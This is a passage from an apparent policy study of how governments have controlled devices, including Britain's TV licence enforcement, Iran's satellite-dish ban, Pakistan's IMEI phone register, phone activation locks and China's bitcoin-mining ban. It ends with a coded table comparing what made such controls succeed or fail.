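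The BBC kept the number of detector vans secret. In a 2008 case quoted by TV Licensing Blog (2008), it argued that publishing the number would change what the public thought of the vans and lead many people to decide not to pay the licence fee. The Information Commissioner, who rules on requests for official information, accepted this argument. *BBC Admits Detector Vans Never Used In Court* (Anorak, 2011) reports that the BBC admitted in 2011 that it had never used detection evidence in court. The vans may have helped officers decide which doors to knock on, but they mattered mainly as advertising. Nobody has measured how many people paid because of them.

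#### Rising evasion

| | 2000–01 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses | 23.4 million issued | 23.25 million in force |
| Estimated evasion | 5.2% (7.6% in a revised model) | 11.93% |
| Estimated lost income | £141 million (£199 million) | about £525 million |
| Visits | 3.2 million | 1.84 million |
| Convictions | 128,894 | 16,489 (calendar 2025) |
| Cost of collection | £132 million | £190.5 million |

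The recent figures are from the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026), which includes an auditors' report. The money figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and the two evasion rates come from different models. Even compared with the higher estimate for 2001, evasion has risen by more than half.

Repealing the shops' duty doesn't seem to have caused a sudden jump in evasion. UKAuthority's *Failed ICT upgrade hindered BBC licence fee collections* gives an evasion rate of 5% to 6% for 2010 to 2015, and 6.2% to 7.2% after that. Part of that increase came from correcting an undercount of homes with a television in the BBC's source of audience figures. The National Audit Office's *TV licence fee collection* (2017) found that the correction raised the estimate for 2015–16 by 1.3%.

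The risk of punishment for not paying has almost disappeared. At £174.50 a license, £525 million in lost income represents about 3 million unpaid licenses, and there were 16,489 convictions, or about one for every 180 unpaid licenses. Even if every court had imposed the maximum fine of £1,000, the expected penalty would have been about £5.50 per unpaid license. Officers made 50% more visits in 2024–25 than in the year before, but sales and successful prosecutions did not rise to match, according to Advanced Television's *MPs warn on BBC licence fee collection effectiveness*. The BBC told Parliament that fewer people now answer the door.

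An unlicensed address is also weaker evidence of evasion than it used to be. If the 2001 rates for television ownership and evasion applied equally to all households, about two-thirds of those without a license were evading. In 2025–26 only 87% of households watched anything that required a license, and the same calculation puts the share of unlicensed households that were evading at about 45%. Any household can now plausibly claim to watch only Netflix. The BBC had 3.7 million declarations that no license was needed, and its research in 2024 suggested that about half of them were wrong. Fewer than 80% of homes now pay, compared with 97% in 2010, according to informitv's *television licences down by half a million* (2026).

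### Iran's satellite dishes

In February 1995 Iran's parliament banned private satellite dishes, which received foreign channels that the government considered immoral or hostile. The law prohibited importing, making and selling the equipment as well as using it. Iran could not enforce the law against manufacturers abroad, and smugglers and local workshops kept supplying dishes, so the authorities enforced the ban mostly against owners.

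Iran had no register of satellite dishes, but they were easy to spot because most owners put them on a roof or balcony, where they had a clear view of the sky. The police and the Basij, a volunteer militia, raided apartment blocks and took dishes from the roofs. Some owners hid their dishes under covers, and others bought new ones after a raid. The law let courts fine a user up to 3 million rials, which was worth several hundred dollars when parliament passed the law, but inflation had reduced its value to about $100 by 2016.

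In July 2016 the Basij destroyed about 100,000 satellite dishes and receivers at a ceremony in Tehran. Its commander, Mohammad Reza Naghdi, added that a million Iranians had handed over their equipment voluntarily. That month the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that 70% of Iranians were breaking the law by having a dish. If 70% of Iran's roughly 24 million households had one, that was about 17 million homes. The equipment destroyed at the ceremony would then be equivalent to about 0.6% of those homes, and the million voluntary handovers to about 6%, assuming that none of the people who handed over equipment bought a replacement.

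Neither man was a neutral source. Naghdi wanted to show that the campaign was working, and Jannati wanted parliament to change the law, which was easier to argue for if most people were ignoring the law. But even if the true figure was half of Jannati's, the ban had failed in about 8 million homes. The government also jammed foreign channels, which degraded reception on every dish in the area without anyone having to visit each home.

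### Copiers, typewriters and sealed radios

Some communist governments went further than Iran and controlled equipment for writing and copying, or fixed what a radio could receive.

Soviet institutions kept their photocopiers in locked rooms, and staff recorded who copied what. People who circulated banned writing mostly used typewriters and carbon paper, which made a few copies at a time. The Interior Ministry ended the controls on copiers in 1989.

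In 1983, Romania required owners to register their typewriters with the police. Each owner had to supply a sample of the machine's type every year so that investigators could match an anonymous leaflet to a typewriter. The police could refuse anyone they considered a threat to public order permission to own one.

In North Korea, legal radios receive only state stations. Officials seal the tuning controls and inspect the seals in people's homes. Listening to foreign broadcasts can lead to a labor camp. Some people break the seals or buy ordinary radios smuggled in from China.

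Ownership by workplaces probably helped the Soviet controls more than the threat of punishment did. Photocopiers were large and expensive, and state institutions owned them, so the government could find them without searching homes and could hold a manager responsible for each one. The manager was a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and could lose their career if someone misused the copier. This didn't work for typewriters in private apartments, so Romania needed a police register.

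Heavy penalties must have deterred many people. They also increase the bribe an owner will pay an inspector to ignore a violation. North Koreans who have left the country often describe bribing officials who caught them with foreign media. Smuggling continued despite the threat of labor camps, but it is hard to say how many people the penalties stopped, because none of these governments published anything like the British estimate of evasion.

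### Why the British register did better

Fixed addresses probably helped enforcement the most. A household can't hide its home, and the post office already had a list of nearly every address, so officers knew where to go when a license was missing. American officials could hear an unlicensed citizens' band user but had to find the radio, which was often in a moving truck. Iranian police could see satellite dishes but had to send people to remove each one, whereas the BBC could start by sending a letter.

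Northern Ireland shows how much enforcement depended on following up letters with visits. It had the same license and database, but violence made visits difficult and in places dangerous. The National Audit Office reports that evasion there was 30.4% at the end of 1994 and 17.6% in March 2001, when England's rate was 4.5%. Some of the gap may reflect hostility to the BBC as a British institution, so the difference in visits may not explain all of it.

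The shops' reports helped less than their place in the law suggests. They identified some new owners sooner than the address list would have, but visits led to far more license sales. Evasion stayed near 5% or 6% for at least a year after the shops' duty to report ended.

Owners could also comply with the British rule without losing the use of their device. A household that paid the fee could watch whatever it liked, and the BBC let people who struggled with the fee pay in weekly cash installments. Registered citizens' band users, by contrast, had to give up the conversations that many of them had bought a radio for, and Iranian owners had to give up their dishes. A government has fewer people to pursue when compliance requires a smaller sacrifice. The BBC could not have pursued many, since even in 2000–01 its officers got no answer at most of the doors they tried.

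A fee can also still work with more evasion than a ban can. In 2000–01, more than a million homes and businesses were breaking the law by not paying, but the BBC lost about 5% of its potential income and could still pay for its programs. A rule meant to keep a dangerous device out of everyone's hands would fail if the same share of people evaded it.

Viewing is becoming harder to link to a home, because people watch on phones and laptops and through accounts that don't show where they live. The BBC has started matching data from its streaming service iPlayer with data bought from other companies to find households that appear to watch without a license. In 2025–26 this brought in about £0.6 million, or 0.1% of the estimated loss.

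## Control through phone networks and power grids

Millions of people own mobile phones and bitcoin-mining machines, but a few operators and power companies serve them all, so a government can act through those companies instead of visiting homes. A phone loses much of its value if no operator will connect it, and a mining machine stops without power. A television, by contrast, works whether or not its owner has paid for a license. To enforce such controls, the companies must be able to tell which devices to cut off and be willing to lose the customers.

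### How a network recognizes a phone

The IMEI, the serial number that Indian law requires phone makers to register, has 15 digits. *Reliability of International Mobile station Equipment Identity (IMEI)* (2020), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, explains what they mean. The GSM Association (GSMA), a trade body for mobile operators, allocates the first eight, which identify the brand and model. The next six are the maker's serial number for the individual handset. The last is a check digit, which catches typing errors when someone reports a stolen phone. Anyone can calculate it from the other 14, so it doesn't prevent forgery.

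When somebody switches on a phone, four things happen:

1. The SIM card proves its identity to the network with a secret key.
2. The phone reports its IMEI.
3. The operator looks up the IMEI in a database called an equipment identity register.
4. If the IMEI is on the blacklist, the operator refuses the connection, even though the SIM card is valid.

The operator can repeat the check whenever the phone moves to a new area or makes a call. But the network can't verify the IMEI that a phone reports, so it treats a phone with a copied number as the original handset. Since June 2002 the technical standards have required makers to protect the IMEI against tampering, but repair tools called flashers can still rewrite it on some models. A blocked phone also keeps working on Wi-Fi.

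If only one operator blocks a stolen phone, the thief can use it with another operator's SIM card. ITU (2026) therefore recommends a central register that sends the same lists to every operator. Pakistan was running one by 2018.

### Pakistan's register

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), which regulates the country's phone networks, built the Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) mainly to keep out smuggled, fake and stolen phones. PTA's manual, *DIRBS SOP 2017* (2017, amended 2019), explains how the system works.

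By 11 each morning, every operator uploads a file listing the IMEIs on its network and the SIM card, phone number and radio technology (2G, 3G or 4G) used with each one. The regulator compares these with the GSMA's list of genuine models, its own list of approved phones and reports of stolen ones. It then sends the operators an updated blacklist, which they must apply within 24 hours. A phone with a fake or duplicated IMEI loses service a day after it first connects. A genuine but unregistered phone keeps service for 60 days, during which the owner can register it and pay the tax.

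The regulator let every phone active on a Pakistani network by January 15, 2019 keep working for the rest of its life. If a phone's IMEI was fake or duplicated, the regulator blacklisted the IMEI but paired the phone with its owner's SIM card. Operators used a second list to make an exception for that SIM card, so the old phone could still connect but new phones with the same IMEI could not. The government avoided cutting off millions of people at once, but the full rules would spread only as fast as people replaced their phones.

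#### Telling a clone from the original

The regulator uses two tests to detect cloned phones, according to *Device Homologation Best Practice*, a presentation by one of its directors (Khalid, 2023). The first compares the radio technology a phone uses with what its model supports. If the IMEI belongs to a 2G model but the phone connects over 4G, the phone is a clone. The second treats an IMEI as duplicated if at least eight phone numbers have been used with it within 30 days and the average is above 2.5.

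Dealers adapted to checks like these. Digital Pakistan describes dealers making a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra appear to be a Nokia 3310, a basic phone. The radio test should catch that if the Nokia is a 2G model. But according to ProPakistani, dealers also took IMEIs from old Samsung, Vivo, Oppo and OnePlus phones. An IMEI from a broken 4G Samsung belongs to an approved 4G model, and only one working phone reports it, so neither test would find anything wrong. Even seven phones sharing that IMEI, each with one number, would stay below the threshold of eight.

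Altering a phone cost much less than paying the tax on it. Profit reports that a senator put the cost of illegally unblocking a phone at 2,000 to 3,000 rupees, when the duty on it was more than 30,000. An owner who cared only about money would therefore choose alteration unless the phone was very likely to be blocked later. The incentive is probably larger for expensive models. In July 2026, Pakistan Customs (2026) put the taxes on an iPhone registered against a national identity card at nearly 210,000 rupees.

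ProPakistani also reports that around 1,500 carriers crossed the border at Chaman each day with one or two phones each. If they did so all year, they would have brought in between 550,000 and 1.1 million phones. That is large compared with the about 1.04 million finished smartphones imported lawfully in the 2025–26 fiscal year, but small compared with the 30 million phones assembled in the country each year.

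#### The figure of 100 million

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the regulator had used the register to block nearly 100 million phones in the fiscal year 2024–25. The News' *PTA blocks nearly 100m mobile devices* (2026) lists 868,000 lost or stolen phones, nearly 72 million fakes and about 27 million phones with duplicated or cloned IMEIs. The country has about 210 million telecom subscriptions and gets roughly 32 million new phones a year, so blocking 100 million phones in a year would have cut off a large part of the population.

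Earlier figures show that these are almost certainly totals since the register began:

| Reported | Lost or stolen | Fake or replica |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 175,000 | 26 million |
| July 2025 | 826,000 | more than 55 million |
| January 2026 | 868,000 | nearly 72 million |

The 2021 figures come from Khalid's *Device Identification Registration and Blocking System*, and those for July 2025 from CW Pakistan (2025). If the regulator had blocked 826,000 stolen phones in all by late July 2025, it can't have blocked 868,000 in fiscal year 2024–25, which ended on June 30. The sum of 100 million may also count some phones twice, because the regulator's next annual report includes clones in the total for fakes.

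The next report, *PTA Blocked 5.8 Million SIMs and 28 Million Fake IMEIs* (Faisal 2026), gives much smaller numbers. It says the regulator blocked about 35,000 lost or stolen phones in 2025–26 and about 28 million fake IMEIs, of which 16 million were clones or duplicates. Even the 28 million is hard to interpret, since it nearly equals a year's supply of new phones. One phone may appear in the count several times, because a handset with two SIM slots has two IMEIs and a dealer can give a blocked phone a new IMEI and resell it. Cloning has the opposite effect, because several phones can share one IMEI. In 2021 the regulator had found 880,780 cloned IMEIs in use with 5.28 million phone numbers, about six each.

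The blocking figures therefore reflect the regulator's activity but are a poor guide to how many illegal phones remain in use. They omit clones that pass both tests. Colombia published a more useful measure, the share of phones linked to more than three SIM cards within 30 days, which was almost 13% in 2016. ITU reports that it fell sharply after the country began acting against duplicates in 2017. Some of the phones counted may have been genuine handsets whose owners kept changing SIM cards.

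#### Tax and local assembly

The effect on tax is easier to see. Khalid reports that customs revenue from phones rose from 22 billion rupees in 2018 to 54 billion in 2019, the year the full rules took effect. Pakistan Customs reports about 121 billion for 2025–26, although much of that growth is due to high inflation. People who registered phones individually, such as travelers, had paid more than 96 billion rupees by then. Before the register, they had paid almost nothing.

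The regulator's figures, in millions of phones, show that lawful supply also recovered. The 2025 figures come from MEA Tech Watch's *Local mobile phone production hits 30.21mn units in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Commercial imports | Assembled in Pakistan | Share assembled locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 2018 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 2019 | 16.3 | 11.7 | 42% |
| 2020 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 35% |
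| 2021 | 10.3 | 24.7 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 21.9 | 93% |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 30.2 | 93% |

The total lawful supply of phones fell from 21.7 million in 2016 to 17.3 million in 2018, then rose by 62% in 2019 and by another third in 2020. Demand is very unlikely to have grown that fast, so many of the extra phones probably replaced ones that smugglers would otherwise have brought in.

The register's part in the growth of local assembly is less certain. Khalid, whose employer ran the register, credits it with giving lawful manufacturers fair competition. But the local share was already rising quickly before 2019, and it fell in 2020, the second year of full blocking. It doubled in 2021, after the government adopted a policy to attract phone manufacturers and began issuing ten-year permits. The register probably made that policy worth having, since an assembler can't compete with untaxed phones, but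 the timing suggests that the register wasn't enough by itself. The local plants also rely on imported kits, which accounted for about 420 billion of the 520 billion rupees that Pakistan spent on phone imports in 2025–26.

The government later also drew phones into the lawful trade by lowering the tax on commercial imports. In 2026 an iPhone that a company imported for sale carried about 150,000 rupees in tax, 60,000 less than one registered against an identity card. Pakistan Customs says the lower tax helped move sales to official importers. It also made the rule cheaper to obey, which reduces the gain from altering an IMEI.

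### Activation locks and stolen phones

Phone makers can block a stolen phone without an operator's help. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When an owner turns on Find My iPhone, Apple's servers link the phone to the owner's account. If someone erases the phone, it must connect to those servers before it can be used again, and it can't be activated without the owner's password. The lock still works if someone changes the SIM card or takes the phone to a country whose operators ignore blacklists. Google added a similar lock to Android in 2015.

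iPhones had a lock before most Samsung phones did, so robberies of the two can be compared. In June 2014 New York's attorney general reported that in the six months after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London. Robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12% in San Francisco and 3% in London. In New York City, thefts of Apple devices also fell faster than robbery and theft in general. A general fall in street crime can't explain why robberies of iPhones fell while those of Samsung phones rose.

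Some thieves may have switched brands, in which case the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting thefts to owners of other phones. Samsung was also selling more phones, so thieves would have come across more of them anyway. The total number of thefts is a better test of the benefit to the public. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, estimated from surveys that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. Such estimates are imprecise, but the drop is large, and it came before most Android phones had a lock.

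The improvement didn't last everywhere. London's police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 29,000 in 2020, when lockdowns kept people off the streets. In October 2025 they said they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 phones to China in a year. Many Chinese operators don't use the international blacklist, so a phone blocked in Britain can still make calls there. If the owner's lock is still on, a thief can try to trick the owner into giving up the password, or sell the phone for parts. Apple extended its lock to some parts in 2024, so a phone repaired with a stolen screen or battery may require the original owner's password.

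Exports weaken a national block on stolen phones. Suppose a stolen phone would sell for $500 at home if it worked and for $100 as parts if it didn't. With no foreign buyers, the block cuts the thief's reward from $500 to $100, or by 80%. If a dealer abroad pays $350 and shipping costs $10 a phone, the thief gets $340, so the block cuts the reward by only 32%. An activation lock works in both countries, so it can lower the foreign price too, unless the buyer can get around it.

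India uses its register to find phones as well as block them. When someone puts a SIM card into a stolen phone, the operator can see which number is using it, and the police can contact that person. Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, reports that the authorities had traced 2.6 million lost or stolen phones and returned about 730,000 of them, or 28%. This tracing works only if the phone stays in India and its IMEI is unchanged.

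### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Power companies see how much electricity a customer uses and when, but they don't receive a serial number from each appliance. The usage data was enough to make the largest bitcoin farms impossible to hide.

Bitcoin miners run machines that rapidly guess numbers, and the bitcoin network pays whoever first finds one that meets its current conditions. A miner's expected income is proportional to its share of all the guesses, so miners measure their equipment's speed in guesses, or hashes, per second. One exahash is a billion billion hashes.

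China was the center of this industry until the government ordered mining to stop in mid-2021, citing financial risk and energy use. Estimates of the country's share of world mining power have since changed a great deal:

| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| May 2021 | about 44% |
| July and August 2021 | near zero |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | about 14% |

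The figures up to 2022 are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. The last figure is from Hashrate Index, a data company, as reported in Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*. The two sources may use different methods, so the fall from 21% to 14% may not be real. CryptoQuant, another data company, put China's share in 2025 at 15% to 20%.

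China's share of the network fell, but it clearly had more mining capacity four years after the ban than a few months after it. In January 2022, its 21% share came to about 40 exahashes per second. By October 2025 the whole network had passed 1,000, so China's 14% was at least 140. Power use grew far less, because newer machines do much more work for the same electricity.

#### Measuring a hidden industry

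Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and shares out the rewards. The pool can see each miner's internet address, which indicates a location. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) combines location data from four pools to make its estimates, though one pool supplied data only until November 2021. The method assumes that miners in these pools resemble other miners and that their internet addresses reflect their true locations.

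Miners can fake their IP addresses by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay in a different country. The Cambridge data put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. A distant relay slows the connection, which sometimes makes a miner lose a reward to someone whose answer arrived sooner. Miners therefore usually prefer a relay close to home, which limits the error in normal times.

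China's reported mining power rose from nearly nothing in August 2021 to 30 exahashes per second in September. The researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built hidden sites for so many machines in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and would have used foreign relays right after the ban, then gone back to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The reported figures of about zero for July and August were therefore probably too low.

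But some of the shutdown was real. The network's total computing power can be estimated from how often it produces new blocks of transactions, regardless of where the miners are. That total dropped to 57 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021 and was at 194, close to its level before the ban, on December 21. Estimates for a single day are noisy, but miners hiding their location with VPNs couldn't have caused a fall like that. Many machines had been switched off, and a large share of them then went abroad. The United States had 35% of the world's mining power by August and 38% by January. Kazakhstan had 18% in August, then suffered power shortages, raised taxes on miners and began its own campaign against unregistered ones.

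Whether the ban succeeded depends on its purpose. It cut miners' electricity use in China, at least for a time, but did little to reduce bitcoin mining worldwide, which had recovered within six months. The Cambridge group also cites research suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint.

#### What a meter can show

The Antminer S19 Pro, a common machine at the time of the ban, draws about 3.25 kilowatts. Running day and night, it uses about 28,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Chinese households used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours each in 2021, so one machine in an apartment would use as much electricity as about 12 households.

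| | Average draw | Use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese household | 0.27 kW | 2,400 kWh |
| One mining machine | 3.25 kW | 28,500 kWh |
| Ten machines | 32.5 kW | 285,000 kWh |
| A farm of 10,000 machines | 32,500 kW | 285 million kWh |

The farm in the last row needs as much electricity as an aluminum smelter that produces about 21,000 tons a year, not counting the farm's cooling fans. A load that size needs its own substation and an agreement with the power company. Trucks bring ore to the smelter and take metal away, but the farm has few workers and almost no deliveries. The farm's electricity use also hardly changes from hour to hour, so its average draw is close to its peak all year. A factory that works two eight-hour shifts on weekdays is busy for only 80 of the week's 168 hours, so its average draw is less than half its peak.

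If the owner moves those 10,000 machines to 1,000 sites with ten machines each, every site draws about as much power as a small workshop, and inspectors need 1,000 successful visits to do what one visit did before. The steady load might still look odd on an hourly meter, but a cold store or a small server room also runs all night. However, the owner then faces higher electricity prices and much more work to keep the machines running.

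The hidden industry would not have stood out in national electricity statistics either. If all of China's mining in January 2022 had used the S19 Pro, 360,000 machines would have drawn about 1.2 gigawatts. Over a year, that is roughly 0.12% of the electricity China used in 2021. Older machines would have used more electricity, but still a tiny share of the total.

Some miners avoided the grid company's meters by using off-grid electricity. The Cambridge group names this, along with small, scattered sites, as one of the main ways they hid. A miner who buys directly from a small hydroelectric dam doesn't appear in the grid company's records, so officials have to find the site by other means.

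#### Why local officials might look away

Mining paid well enough to justify considerable effort. In January 2022, an S19 Pro supplied about one part in 1.7 million of the network's computing power. Miners together earned around 900 new bitcoins a day, worth about $36 million at $40,000 each, so the machine brought in about $21 a day, or $7,700 a year. Its electricity cost $1,400 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which left about $6,300 to cover the price of the machine and the risk of losing it.

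These calculations suggest that one of the government's penalties, a higher electricity price, was weak. Morris (2022), in *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China*, reports that officials planned to check schools, hospitals and other public institutions with subsidized power, and to charge the higher price to those they caught mining. Running the machine would have lost money only if electricity cost more than about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, over three times what Chinese households normally paid. That threshold would drop if the price of bitcoin fell, and a public official might fear disgrace more than a large bill.

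Power companies and local governments could also profit from mining. By 2025 miners were returning to energy-rich regions such as Xinjiang. One miner there told Reuters, as summarized by Blockhead, that mining used power the region could not send elsewhere and that new projects were under construction. At three cents per kilowatt-hour, a farm like the one in the example would pay a local supplier about $8.5 million a year for power that would otherwise go to waste. The supplier is what Kraakman calls a gatekeeper, and the prospect of losing that revenue would discourage it from turning the farm away. The national government could order inspections, but it would depend on provincial officials to carry them out.

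Miners also used spare space in data centers, which developers had overbuilt. This hid the mining well, because a data center normally draws a lot of power around the clock. An AI data center and a mining farm can look the same on a meter, so an inspector would have to go inside to see which machines are running.

Equipment sales, which don't depend on internet addresses, also suggest that mining really has come back. Canaan, which makes mining machines, got 2.8% of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025.

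China also did very little to control such sales through the manufacturers. Canaan and its two larger rivals, Bitmain and MicroBT, make nearly all the world's bitcoin mining machines, and all three started in China. Bitmain stopped shipping to customers in mainland China in October 2021, but the government let the industry keep making machines for export. A strict ban on domestic sales could have kept miners from replacing their machines with newer models, which they need to do every few years because old machines eventually earn less than their electricity costs.

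## Which features went with success

China tried to stop bitcoin mining through power companies and local inspectors, while the three firms that make nearly all the mining machines kept making them. A rule on those firms might have worked better, but one case isn't enough to tell, so the table below compares 13 controls. It includes only controls that a government or central bank ordered or arranged, which excludes film studios' copy protection, Nvidia's limiter, the Xbox One and activation locks. It also leaves out the controls on Soviet copiers, Romanian typewriters and North Korean radios, because there are no usable figures for them.

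The codes follow these rules:

- Makers: how many makers the rule acted on. "Few" means up to 20 and "dozens" means 21 to 99. "None" means that the rule acted on owners, networks or power companies instead.
- Unit cost: low is under $1,000 and high is over $100,000, at the prices of the time.
- Units: how many devices were in use in the market that the rule covered. Small is under 10,000 and large is over 5 million.
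- Detectability: high if outsiders could tell, without going in, that a particular address or account probably had a device. Medium means that they had to trace it or visit likely sites, and low means that they had to search.
- Substitutes: what users could get outside the rule within five years of the date shown. "Good" means the same result at a similar or lower cost, "some" means a worse or more expensive result, and "poor" means nothing close.
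- Dependence: high if a company could stop a particular device from doing its main job, and medium if owners needed the supplier for service or upgrades.
- Demand: how many owners wanted what the rule took away. Strong means most of them and weak means very few. Taxes and fees count as medium, because owners who paid could still use the device.
- Coverage: the share of devices that had the built-in limit, appeared on a register or passed through a check. High is over three-quarters and low is under one-quarter.
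- Compliance: the share of users who obeyed, with the same cutoffs. "Built in" means that the limit worked without any decision by the user.
- Effect: strong if the harm fell a lot and the rule was probably the main reason, partial if it fell only in some places or for a time, and weak if it hardly fell.

A question mark means that there is no usable figure.

| Control | Makers | Unit cost | Units | Detectability | Substitutes | Dependence | Demand | Coverage | Compliance | Effect |
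|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc plants, China, 1996 | Dozens | High | Small | Medium | Good | Low | Strong | High | Medium | Partial |
| Disc burners, police seizures, 2004 | None | Low | Large | Low | Good | Low | Medium | Low | ? | Weak |
| Banknote detection, 2003 | Few | Low | Large | Low | Some | Low | Weak | High | Built in | Unclear |
| Digital music recorders, US, 1992 | Few | Low | ? | Low | Good | Low | Medium | High | Built in | Weak |
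| Clipper phones, US, 1993 | Few | Medium | Small | Low | Good | Low | Strong | Low | Optional | Weak |
| Cellular scanners, US, 1994 | Dozens | Low | ? | Low | Good | Low | Medium | Medium | Built in | Unclear |
| Powerful computers, US exports, 1998 | Few | High | Small | Medium | Some | Medium | Medium | High | ? | Unclear |
| Citizens' band radio, US, 1975 | None | Low | Large | Medium | Poor | Low | Strong | Medium | Low | Weak |
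| Television license, Britain, 2001 | None | Low | Large | High | Poor | Low | Medium | High | High | Strong |
| Satellite dishes, Iran, 1995 | None | Low | Large | High | Some | Low | Strong | Low | Low | Weak |
| Phone register, Pakistan, 2019 | None | Low | Large | High | Poor | High | Medium | High | ? | Partial |
| Large mining farms, China, 2021 | None | Medium | Medium | High | Good | High | Strong | High | Medium | Partial |
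| Small mining sites, China, 2021 | None | Medium | Medium | Low | Good | Low | Strong | Low | Low | Weak |

Some codes are rough guesses, especially those for demand. Nobody counted machines at large and small mining sites separately, so both rows use the figure for the whole country.

### Four comparisons

#### Unit cost: disc plants and disc burners

Pirates used pressing lines and burners to make much the same product, but pressing lines cost far more. An investor in a Zhuhai plant had spent $4 million on equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Piracy Crackdown Targets U.S.-Linked Firms*. Burners cost less than $200 by 1999, when manufacturers sold more than 14 million of them, according to StorageNewsletter.

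Seizures hurt plant owners much more than burner owners. In 2005 police around the world seized 78 pressing lines and about 40,000 burners, IFPI reports. The lines were worth about $156 million, at $2 million each, and the burners $8 million, at $200 each. The seized burners equal less than 0.3% of the number sold in 1999 alone, so pirates had no trouble replacing them. Stereophile's *Pirates Awash In Swag* cites an industry estimate that sales of burned pirate discs tripled in 2001 to 450 million, by which time burners and plants had roughly equal shares of pirate production.

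Burners were also harder to detect, partly because cheap machines are usually small and sell in large numbers. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of unit cost from the effects of the features that come with it.

The high price of pressing lines didn't sustain China's success either. A little over two years after China joined the World Trade Organization in late 2001, IIPA complained that piracy rates there were still above 90% and that exports of pirate discs, particularly DVDs, had resumed the year before. By 2006 China had 92 plants with 1,482 lines, according to IIPA. Many of those plants did lawful work, but ten years earlier 34 plants had been enough to cause a trade dispute.

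#### Demand and substitutes: banknote detection and Clipper

For both banknote detection and the Clipper chip, officials asked a handful of manufacturers to build in a limit, and no law required anyone to adopt it. Banknote detection went into tens of millions of devices, while the Clipper program planned for 9,000 phones and left most of the ones it bought in storage. The number of manufacturers can't explain this difference, since both cases had few.

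Demand and substitutes are the more likely explanation. Few buyers wanted to print banknotes, but people who wanted private calls could get free software that didn't give the government a key. Clipper's high price makes the comparison imperfect.

The comparison also provides more evidence about coverage than about effect. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) put the counterfeiting rate for American notes among the lowest of any major currency, but it was praising the security features on the notes themselves. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes detection in computers and printers as only one layer of protection. The central banks seem to think that layer is worth paying for. According to Currency News, they renewed their agreement with Digimarc, whose digital watermark is central to the system, two years early, extending it to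 the end of 2029.

#### Supplier dependence: citizens' band radios and phones

Four FCC teams could have found about 4,000 citizens' band violators a year. Pakistan's phone operators blocked about 28 million fake IMEIs in 2025–26. Even if each illegal phone was counted ten times, the operators blocked about 2.8 million phones without visiting anyone.

Phones are easy to find and disable because they depend on a network. The identifying circuit that the FCC considered for radios would have helped it find violators, but not cut them off. Similarly, Iranian police could see satellite dishes from the street but could not turn them off remotely. When a state can detect devices but not disconnect them, it has to pay for a visit to each owner.

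Pakistan also required less of phone owners, who could pay a tax and keep full use of their phones, while radio users had to give up casual conversation. People would probably have resisted the register more if it had banned a common use of phones.

#### Detectability: mining farms and small sites

A power company can easily spot a farm of 10,000 mining machines, but not the same machines spread over 1,000 sites. Nobody measured what share of each kind of site closed, so the compliance codes in these two rows are inferred from how the sites that stayed open hid.

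A mining farm is also easier to cut off, because it needs a special agreement with its power company. Large farms supplied directly by small dams don't appear in the grid company's records, so they could help separate the effect of being easy to detect from the effect of depending on a power company, but there are no figures for them. Detection helped only as long as officials wanted to act on it, as mining's later return to Xinjiang suggests.

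### Coverage came easily, but effect did not

Six of the 13 rules acted on makers. Four of these achieved high coverage, and the scanner rule might have too if more owners had replaced their old sets. Having few makers was not enough, as Clipper shows, because customers could buy something else. But when every maker had to follow the rule, or had no objection to it, a few firms could build the limit into a whole product category.

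None of the six had a strong effect. The digital recorder rule is the clearest failure. It covered nearly every recorder in its category, but people copied music on computers instead. A maker can remove a capability from its own product, but people who want it enough will use another product if they can find one that has it.

All six rules with a weak effect faced good substitutes, strong demand or both. Of the four rules that faced neither, the British television license had a strong effect, Pakistan's phone register had a partial one, and the rules on banknote detection and computer exports had effects that nobody measured well. Substitutes and demand therefore fit the outcomes better than the number of makers does. The television license, the only strong success, relied on a list of addresses and placed no limits on makers.

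Disc plants and mining farms don't fit this pattern. The rules on both had some effect, even though demand was strong and substitutes were good. China stopped most pirate disc exports for several years, and its ban on mining shut down much of the industry or drove it abroad.

### The case for scarce suppliers and high prices

Those two exceptions support a different reading of the record, in which rules succeeded mainly because suppliers were scarce and each unit was expensive. A pressing line cost around $2 million, and a large mining farm costs far more, though a single mining machine does not. Both needed large premises, and closing one removed a lot of capacity. Of the six rules that faced strong demand, only the two exceptions had any noticeable effect.

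Substitutability may also be partly a matter of price. Disc burners replaced pressing lines once they cost a few hundred dollars. Clusters became a way around export limits as ordinary processors got faster and cheaper, and encryption software replaced special phones once people had computers that could run it. On this view, a control fails when the capability it restricts becomes cheap, and the arrival of a substitute is the same event. The Stanford study of computer exports fits this view, since its six factors included price, size and number sold.

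The export limits give this reading some further support, since buyers in China could not easily get an equivalent computer from a maker outside the controls. That support covers only coverage and availability, because nobody showed how much the limits slowed weapons programs.

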